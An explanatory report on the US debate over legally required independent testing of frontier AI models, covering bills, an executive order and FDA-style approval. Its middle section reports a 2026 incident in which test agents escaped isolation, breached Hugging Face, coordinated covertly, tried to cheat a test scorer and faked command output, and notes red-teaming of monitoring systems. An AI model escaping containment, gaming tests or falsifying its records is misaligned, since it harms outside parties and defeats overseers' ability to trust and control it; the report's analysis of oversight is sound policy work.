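# The debate over legally required independent testing of frontier AI models before release

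## What a legal testing requirement consists of

Independent testing before release means that someone other than the developer examines a new AI model for dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company can use it. The debate is over whether the law should require this for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. As of early December 2026, such testing is common but mostly voluntary. The European Union and China have some binding rules, but the United States has no federal law that requires testing. In June 2026, President Donald Trump invited developers, through Executive Order 14409, to give the government early access to their models, but the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Several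 members of Congress have written bills that would make testing mandatory.

None of those bills is close to passing. Lawmakers have no clear consensus on the core ideas for a final law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats take over Congress in January 2027 with Trump still in the White House, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Meanwhile, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September, and on 3 December the White House announced that the signatories would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

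The term "mandatory testing" covers bills with different requirements. Some only require a company to post its own test results on a website, while others let a government office keep a model off the market.

### What testers do with a model

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can give serious help with harms such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or can act outside its developer's control. The developer first gives the tester access to a near-final version, often through a connection to a model that stays on the company's own computers. The tester then tries to draw out everything the model can do. For cyberattacks, the tester may have the model attack a practice network with planted weaknesses. For biology, specialists may ask it to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure and then grade its answers. Testers give the model tools, let it try many times and rework the instructions,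 because a model that does badly at first may do well on a later attempt.

To test for dangerous capabilities, testers need a version of the model without safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Otherwise, a refusal looks like an inability. Developers therefore give such versions to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. Testers also try to get past the safeguards on the version meant for the public, for instance by disguising a forbidden request as a harmless one. A model can do badly on the first test and well on the second if, for example, it knows how to break into a hospital network but reliably refuses to do so.

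After testing, the tester reports to the developer, a public body or both, ideally early enough for the developer to fix problems before release. A completed attack shows that the model is capable of it, but a failed attack may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers ran out of time or ideas. The reliability of a report that finds no problems therefore depends largely on how much access and time the testers had, both of which a testing law sets.

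### Five choices in every proposal

The drafters of such a law must decide which models it covers, who tests them, what the testers may see, how long they have, and what happens after a bad result.

Drafters have defined frontier models by computing power, money and measured ability. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July and his co-sponsor Lori Trahan has since revised, uses the first two. The July text defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training. Developers can calculate that number before training starts, so the rule is easy to apply, but the number is only a rough guide to danger. The heavier duties depend on company size. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending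 over three years must publish a safety framework (its plan for spotting and handling dangerous capabilities) and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain a licensed private verifier.

Both money conditions have to hold, so a company that had spent $20 billion and earned $1 billion would stay out of the top tier however dangerous its model. Under Anthropic's policy framework, the basis for a draft bill that the company has shared with members of Congress, meeting either condition is enough. It covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act also lets the official in charge raise its thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. If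 more efficient training methods produced dangerous abilities with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would presumably have to amend the law to cover such models.

The executive order instead covers models based on their measured abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates the covered models using a classified benchmark of cyber skills. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts this with the European Union's published criteria. A benchmark tracks the danger more closely than a spending figure does. But a developer cannot check its own model against a secret test, and someone has to test each candidate just to learn whether the rules apply to it.

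The bills differ on whether public officials or private firms should do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act rely on private "independent verification organizations" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a firm must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry to get a verifier's licence, but the developer still hires its own verifier, much as a company hires its accountants.

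Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the NSA to do the testing. He argues that outside organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His point about clearances has some force when the benchmark is classified. The think tank Third Way accepts either government or private testing in *Check Before Launch*, and lists CAISI and private verifiers as two of the strongest options.

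The choice of what testers may see gets the least public attention. The FRONTIER Act entitles a verifier to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and whatever else it reasonably needs. The developer may impose security rules if it tailors them narrowly to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The clause on verifiers' access doesn't mention a version of the model without safeguards or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let whoever holds them run and alter it). To get either, a verifier would have to argue that the assessment reasonably required it. The verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report. Yearly auditors have weaker access rights, since the developer may forbid them to take notes or copies and may insist that they read everything on its premises.

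The executive order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days, which the administration cut from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered one week would be within the terms. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, sets an evaluation period of 30 days with a possible 30 more. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, MeriTalk reports. This protects companies from a slow agency, but it also means that models can be released without a completed evaluation if the agency doesn't have enough staff.

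A testing law also has to set out what happens when a model does badly. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer's precautions as acceptable if the expected benefits of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model may carry more risk than a less useful one. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. Under Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that large-scale harm is both foreseeable and near. The harm would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause damage above $1 billion. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Evidence from a few weeks of testing will often be inconclusive, and the outcome then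 depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft puts that burden on the government, so a model could be released if its danger is suspected but unproven.

### Four versions of the requirement

Proposals fall into four types, depending on who does the testing and who can stop a release. An *approval requirement* forbids release until a public body has cleared the model. Examples include licensing and "FDA-style" schemes, named after the US Food and Drug Administration's control over new medicines. An *access requirement* makes the developer give a public body the model before release but gives that body no general power to block it. An *audit requirement* makes developers let independent reviewers examine their models or safety practices at intervals, which need not coincide with releases. A *disclosure requirement* makes developers publish their own safety plans and test results.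 California has had a law of this kind since 1 January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large AI companies to report their safety standards and catastrophic risks, according to Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025).

| Version | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
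| Approval requirement | A public body, or private verifiers on whom it relies | The public body, by withholding clearance | MONITOR Act (bill) |
| Access requirement | A public body | The developer | Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) |
| Audit requirement | Private reviewers | The developer, unless the law adds an emergency power | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
| Disclosure requirement | The developer | The developer | California's 2026 law |

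Actual bills combine these kinds of requirement. The FRONTIER Act imposes disclosure duties on every frontier developer and audits on the larger ones, and Hashim and colleagues report that all three leading bills, including the revised FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous models. The American AI Security Act falls between access and approval, since the NSA's recommendations bind the developer only if the agency finishes on time. Practice can also differ from the text. Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act's approval rule would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, although the executive order rules out mandatory clearance.

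### Release and internal use

Release means making a model available to anyone outside the company that built it. Developers usually start using a model internally before then, for instance to write code, while colleagues prepare it for customers and testers examine it. A test "before release" can therefore come weeks or months after internal use begins. Such a test still helps guard against misuse by customers. It does less about a model that acts outside its developer's control, because that can happen on the developer's own computers before any customer has access.

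The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except one that receives it mainly to develop or evaluate it. Lending a model to a tester does not count, and neither does the company's own use, so the duty to publish a report before or at deployment does not apply to a model used only inside the company. The July text partly fills this gap. Verifiers of the largest developers must also assess the risks of internal use, in reports at least every six months, and large developers must normally send the Commerce Department a summary of those risks every three months. Because these checks are periodic, a company could use a new model internally for most of a quarter before one of them covered it.

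The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order the shutdown of a dangerous system, has a wider gap. The bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach began inside an internal test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might well not have covered it.

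The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest here, since government evaluators would test a model before internal as well as external deployment. This would close the gap in principle, but internal use, unlike a release, often has no clear start date, because engineers try out unfinished versions throughout training. A rule that requires testing before internal use therefore has to specify which version counts as the model.

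## The case for making independent testing compulsory

Outside testers already examine many frontier models without a law requiring developers to allow it, so supporters of a law have to explain why that isn't enough. Their argument has four premises. If a frontier model does serious damage, much of it will fall on people other than the developer. The developer knows more about the model than anyone else and can withhold what it knows. Competition rewards the company that releases first. And companies that promise careful testing will weaken the promise once it delays their work or costs them money. Supporters conclude that the law must require testing.

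Solid evidence has supported the first two premises since the summer of 2026. The evidence for the third is mostly indirect, and the evidence for the fourth is mixed.

### Harm to outsiders

Crash tests and drug trials mainly protect the people who use the product. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in its essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that powerful models can also harm people who never use them. A thief could steal the weights and use the model for attacks, or an employee could misuse it in secret. A model could also pursue aims that nobody gave it, even during training.

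When a company decides how long to test a model, it has more reason to consider its own possible losses than losses to strangers. Lawsuits narrow this gap because victims can make the company pay. They do less to narrow it for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and an engineered pandemic could cost far more than any AI company is worth. Liability is therefore a reasonable alternative to testing when the likely harm is a hacked server, but a poor one for the harms that dangerous-capability tests look for.

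### The Hugging Face incident

METR was writing about possibilities, but an actual case came in July 2026, while OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several of its models, including a research model it had no plans to release. Each running copy of a model, or agent, had its own isolated virtual computer. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another, but they got around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 11 July they began breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on the tests, some of which may have had no solution.

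The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company. Neither Hugging Face nor Modal's customer was involved in OpenAI's test. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during tests before release.

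The accident also harmed OpenAI. Its agents read 956 stored secrets in the company's own systems, and OpenAI later put its largest planned training run on hold. Developers therefore have some incentive of their own to prevent such accidents, but that incentive was not enough to prevent this one.

OpenAI had warnings that outsiders did not. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, has pointed out that incidents companies identify may never reach the authorities or the public. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, has written of "an open secret among AI developers" about incidents of this kind.

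The premise about knowledge needs one correction, because the information had not reached the people at OpenAI who needed it. By the company's own account, the leaders who handled the security response in early July did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen it weeks before.

Outside testers can sometimes find weaknesses that a developer's own staff miss. METR (2026) reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, did the same at OpenAI and published their results in October.

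### An outside review on the company's terms

After the breach, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

The reviewers also interpreted the agents' motives differently from OpenAI. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept results they had obtained by cheating. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated, agents had faked the output of some command. These fakes were small trials and easy to spot, but testers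 rely on such records, so they need to know that a model can alter them.

The review also shows the limits of voluntary access. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned fixes, according to a separate summary by Greenblatt (2026). OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. The researchers took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments.

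They also wrote that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside reviewers in future had affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI see this as a reason to make testing compulsory. As far as they know, the only people who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). They want a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence after a plane crash. According to Common Dreams, they describe agents hiding their behaviour from OpenAI's staff, which goes further than the review. Greenblatt reports that agents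 only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool a scoring program.

Compulsion might make companies share less. OpenAI handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still running, but a company that expected penalties might hand over only what the law required. Arnold and Llerena propose statutory protection for certain confidential information, which could ease the problem. But a reviewer who depends on being invited back also has a reason to be lenient, and a legal right of access would remove that reason.

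### Competition and the record of voluntary promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that they would have outside experts test their systems before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. The Seoul commitment to outside testing was weaker than the White House one, since companies agreed only to consider external evaluations where appropriate.

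In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed insiders, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests. Testers had months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with a forthcoming model. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. The shorter tests did not break either set of promises, because neither specified a minimum testing time.

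In August 2025, sixty UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an explicit promise it had made in the Seoul commitments, because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without publishing details of its safety tests. Google published a report on the model some weeks after the release and said that it was meeting its commitments. Under the Seoul commitments, no one had the job of deciding whether a company had kept its word.

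Anthropic's change bears most directly on competition. In February 2026 the company rewrote its safety framework and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic thus acknowledged that its rivals' progress limits its own caution. It did not retreat from outside testing, however. METR's published reviews from 2026 include a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports.

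OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face breach is also evidence against a simple story of decline. It paused some training and delayed the release of its Astra model despite the competition. But it did so after a public embarrassment, while state attorneys general were asking it to preserve documents, so the episode is weak evidence of how a company behaves without outside scrutiny.

Overall, companies have let outsiders examine more of their work since 2023 but have kept control of the terms. Frontier developers still largely decide how to evaluate their models, which results justify a release and what outsiders learn, according to Tech Policy Press. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined 19 other organizations in telling Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. On this evidence, the best argument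 for a law is that it would set the terms of testing, because companies that refuse all testing are not the main problem.

A law would also change developers' incentives. A company that spends an extra month on tests loses ground to rivals that release in the meantime. If every developer has to spend that month, a company can be careful without losing its place to a domestic rival. This reasoning holds even if every developer means well, which makes it stronger than an argument based on companies' bad faith.

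The same premises could support other compulsory measures, such as incident reporting, stricter liability or a federal investigator. Legal duties can also be withdrawn. President Biden's 2023 executive order required frontier developers to share safety-test information with the government, but the Trump administration rescinded it (Fortune, 2026). A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, which is one reason supporters are looking to Congress.

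### Release as the wrong moment

A law requiring a test before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened during internal testing. METR had argued eighteen months earlier that testing before release does little about the theft of a model and nothing about misuse or misbehaviour inside the company. It still called such testing "likely a necessary measure", but objected that developers and testers treated unreleased models as completely safe.

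Supporters of compulsory testing mostly respond by proposing that the duty apply earlier. METR called for, at minimum, a test before widespread internal use. ARI and its co-signatories want models examined more before both internal and external deployment, and the first recommendation in IAPS's policy analysis *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* is to govern internal deployment. Representative Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would add audit and disclosure duties where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*; that work happens almost entirely inside companies.

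An earlier test would have only partly helped in July. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during a training run, so the trouble began before OpenAI had a finished model to test. The accident also grew out of a capability test. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during testing before release. A law that requires more tests creates more occasions for accidents, whoever runs the tests.

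The details of the July test suggest a different kind of check. OpenAI ran these evaluations without the safeguards of its public products or the monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of trouble. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, and the outside reviewers did not examine it.

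If the estimate is right, the most useful outsider would have been an auditor of safety practices, who would have asked whether the monitors were on, whether the isolation held and who could stop a run. Testers of finished models usually don't ask those questions, so the incident is a stronger argument for compulsory audits of internal work than for compulsory tests at release.

### What a passed test leaves open

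A failed attack doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because the test may have missed it. OpenAI designed the July evaluation to measure agents working alone, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached on its own. Scoring them one at a time would have underrated what the model could do in a group.

Results also depend on which version the tester examines. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A test of the public product alone might have missed the behaviour almost entirely.

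The same problem affects outside evaluations. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. Within three weeks, agents running that model had joined the attack, though Greenblatt puts their share of the activity at only about 5 percent. METR's evaluation may still have been correct, because in July the agents were working with reduced safeguards and could learn from hundreds of others.

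Supporters reply that a test can be worth requiring even if it can't prove safety. Regulators require drug trials because the trials catch many common side effects, even though they miss rare ones. This is a good reply as long as people treat a clean result as limited evidence of safety.

Critics worry that a company could advertise a passed test as proof of safety, and that officials and customers could then take fewer precautions than they would have without any test. OpenAI's own checks give a small example of misplaced confidence. The company had tested and validated the isolated environment from which the agents escaped. After the security response in early July, it rebuilt the affected software on 8 July and resumed its evaluations. That same day, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. Those checks were internal, and it is harder to say how a developer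 would behave after passing an independent test.

This objection is strongest against approval requirements, because a pass then means that a public body has endorsed the model. It is weaker if testers must publish what they examined, for how long and with what access. Wijk and colleagues did roughly that, listing the questions outside their scope and warning that they had relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse the transcripts. A legislature could also provide that passing a test is no defence in court, so that developers would still have a reason to look for what the testers missed.

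Supporters also respond that testing should be continuous. According to AP, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models is among the leading proposals in Congress. Under such a rule, a test result could expire when the developer gave the model new tools or ran it in larger groups, and reviewers could read monitoring records as well as test scores. Some of this already happens voluntarily. METR's 2026 reviews cover internal monitoring and company risk reports as well as models due for release.

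Continuous evaluation means a mistaken result stands for less time, but it can't guarantee that the next result is right. It may also become harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. Reviewers who watch a model continuously depend on accurate records of what it did. METR argued in October that developers should protect the tools that keep those records as critical security infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour.

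## Approval before release: licensing and FDA-style proposals

Supporters of an approval requirement often cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as the precedent. Most bills that people compare with the FDA's system are weaker, and some leave the final decision with the developer. The bills differ most over what happens when the evidence is unclear or the reviewers are late. Reviewers would often face unclear evidence, since a test that finds no problems proves little about a model.

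### How drug approval works

A company first tests a promising drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials, which may start after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to up to about 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and phase 3 up to several thousand, often with a comparison group that takes a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers expose more people only after the earlier trials have turned up no disqualifying harm.

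The company then applies for permission to sell the drug. By law, the company must provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works, and tests showing that it is safe for the use on its label. FDA reviewers aim to decide a standard application in about ten months and a priority one in about six. If they run late, the drug stays off the market. Once the drug is on sale, its maker must report serious side effects, and the FDA can require new studies or withdraw its approval.

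### Where a model differs from a drug

Staged testing carries over fairly well from drugs to AI. A developer can give a new model to its own staff, then to a few trusted customers, then to everyone. But the people at risk in a drug trial have agreed to take part, while a test of an AI model can harm people who haven't, as happened in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The FDA can stop a risky trial before it begins, but most of the AI bills control only the release and include no similar check on testing.

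The standard of evidence for drugs is harder to copy. Researchers in a drug trial can observe the outcome they care about. Testers can't let people make a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps them, so they use substitutes such as exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks. Drug reviewers also weigh side effects against the benefit of a labelled use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. A reviewer would have to decide how much help with medical research makes up for some extra help to a poisoner.

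The burden of proof changes too. A drug maker has to show that patients improve, but an AI developer would have to show that certain harms can't happen, which no number of failed attacks can prove. A regulator who took this burden literally would never clear a frontier model. In practice, the developer would have to show that it ran specified tests and that its safeguards held. That is a reasonable demand, but it gives much less assurance than a successful drug trial.

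Unlike a pill, an AI model can change after approval. Developers update their models and connect them to new tools, and a model's behaviour can change greatly with the instructions and software around it. An approval would therefore have to specify a version and a setting, and officials would have to decide which changes require a new review. Leading models are now replaced within months, so a model could be out of date before a ten-month review ended.

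Of the parts of FDA-style regulation, monitoring after sale carries over best to AI. Developers can report incidents, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it quickly. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so the decision to release one is final.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the analogy with drug approval in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends on a required minimum of experiments. They found the analogy weak in several places. Regulators would struggle to define the product, and the harms are so uncertain that nobody can put reliable probabilities on them. Risks can also spread from one system to others, and many firms build, adapt and distribute a model. Carpenter and Ezell didn't rule out approval,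 but they recommended that regulators learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and wait for testing methods to improve.

Critics' objections are stronger against a licence that certifies a model as safe in general than against a review of a few named dangers. Testers can define what counts as breaking into a practice network, and they can compare people who have the model with people who don't. The involvement of many firms is also less of a problem if the law makes the original developer responsible for the review and requires another when someone substantially modifies the model. The hardest objection to answer is that the harms are uncertain, because this uncertainty is the main reason to want a review but also the main reason a reviewer can't set a sensible pass mark.

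### From licences to a testing programme

The licensing debate in Congress began in earnest on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also called for safety standards that included tests for dangerous capabilities, and for audits by independent experts. At the same hearing, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, called for an FDA-like safety review before wide deployment. Altman's proposal would license the developer's work, while Marcus's would review the product, and later proposals often combine the two.

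In July 2023 Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, some of them staff of AI companies, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that frontier models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and capable models spread quickly. They called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, with licensing as one option. But they thought licensing would be justified only for the riskiest activities, and that imposing it on the models of the time could burden developers more than the danger warranted.

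In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who had led the May hearing, proposed a one-page framework that would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 to get a licence from an independent oversight body. Licensed companies would have to manage their risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The framework did not specify what test results were required, so it was unclear whether a licensed company could release a model that had done badly.

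The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They considered it infeasible because the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling, so more and more people can build one, and a government could stop them only with very intrusive enforcement. They also doubted that licences would help, since malicious users wouldn't apply for them and the rules would concentrate AI in a few companies. Many products would then depend on the same few models, and a single flaw would affect all of them. They preferred to strengthen defences at the points that attackers target.

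Falling costs still mean that a licence can delay the spread of an ability but can't prevent it. The delay may be worthwhile, for instance if defenders use it to fix the software flaws that a new model can find. The argument about malicious users looks weaker after July 2026, because OpenAI's own agents did the damage. OpenAI would surely have held a licence, so a licensing body would have had direct authority over it, though only a licence with conditions on internal testing would have been relevant.

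In December 2024, U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the most detailed bill of the period, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would design an evaluation, but the developer would run it and send in the results. Officials could then open a review, to be finished within 90 days, and prohibit release if they found "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. A company could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

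The bill contained a rough equivalent of a drug trial's comparison group. Officials would set a "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create such a threat without a frontier model, and the evaluation would measure how much the model increased it. In other respects the bill was looser than drug law. The office could choose not to review a model at all, and no clause expressly barred release while a review was pending. The government also had to find a model too dangerous before it could block its release, whereas the FDA can refuse a drug for insufficient evidence alone. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in early January 2025.

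By then licensing had been losing support for more than a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required only reports of test results, and a bipartisan Senate roadmap of May 2024 only asked committees to work out when a testing requirement would be justified. Opponents argued that licences would protect the largest companies from competitors. The bigger problem was probably that supporters had no disaster to cite, since companies had released models as capable as GPT-4 without one. Trump then made the race with China a priority, and in May 2025 Altman himself told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

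Hawley and Blumenthal responded in September 2025 with a more modest Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to FedScoop, the proposal came as Trump was turning away from his predecessor's focus on safety. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join the programme and hand over what the department requested, including code, training data and model weights. A company that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

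The bill does not make release depend on the test results, although it sounds like an approval requirement. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, and the developer could release the model the next day without a fine. The bill also doesn't set a deadline for the tests or require the department to finish them before release. This report therefore classifies it as an access requirement, with a heavy penalty for refusing access.

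The bill, which hasn't become law, leaves licensing for later. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing based on the test data. It would also have to develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, including nationalization. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Gathering evidence before writing a licensing rule is close to what Carpenter and Ezell advised. But the bill would give officials no power to act on a serious danger they discovered in the meantime.

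### Why approval returned in 2026

Mandatory review was back under discussion in Congress before the Hugging Face breach. On 2 June 2026, when Trump signed the order inviting developers to share models voluntarily, Representative Josh Gottheimer complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He wanted to require developers of models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities to share them with the government before release. By signing the order, Trump had already accepted that some models were dangerous enough for officials to examine first, which left Congress to argue about whether a company could decline.

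In July, Senator Mark Warner published a plan for a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Crowell & Moring. Bill text from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) on testing before public release defines frontier models by their performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, and includes models that someone could modify to perform that well. Like the executive order's classified benchmark, this definition depends on what a model can do, not on computing power.

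The breach gave supporters the case they had lacked in 2023. The AI Kill Switch Act followed within days of OpenAI's disclosure and would let the government order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry should slow down so that safety work could catch up. In an exit poll from the November midterms cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, although the question didn't separate model safety from the cost of electricity.

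Altman and the two senators had wanted a new body with broad authority over AI. Gottheimer's later bill relies on an existing security agency and covers a short list of weapons-related dangers. These limits probably make it easier for Republicans such as his co-sponsor, Mike Lawler, to support.

### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September, almost two months before he and Lawler introduced it. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would first write regulations for "covered foundation models" with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. A developer would then have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The developer would have to do this before the model's first release and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The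 second requirement addresses changes made after approval, though its effect depends largely on what the regulations count as substantial.

The NSA would look for abilities that could help someone carry out serious cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The list of dangers doesn't include a model's tendency to act outside its developer's control, so a review could miss that tendency unless it showed up as a cyber threat. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, the NSA could extend its 30-day review only once. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the NSA missed its deadline.

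During the review, the developer has to wait even if nobody has shown that its model is dangerous, as with the FDA. If the agency hasn't acted by the deadline, the burden shifts to the government, and the developer gets permission without having to prove anything. Reviews of models that are hard to evaluate are the most likely to miss the deadline, so the default would favour the developer when the danger is least understood.

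Under a 1938 American law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied unless the government objected, and officials could extend the period to 180 days. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly judged the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the waiting period. By the time the company withdrew the application in 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. That year Congress changed the law to require the FDA's approval before a company could sell a new drug.

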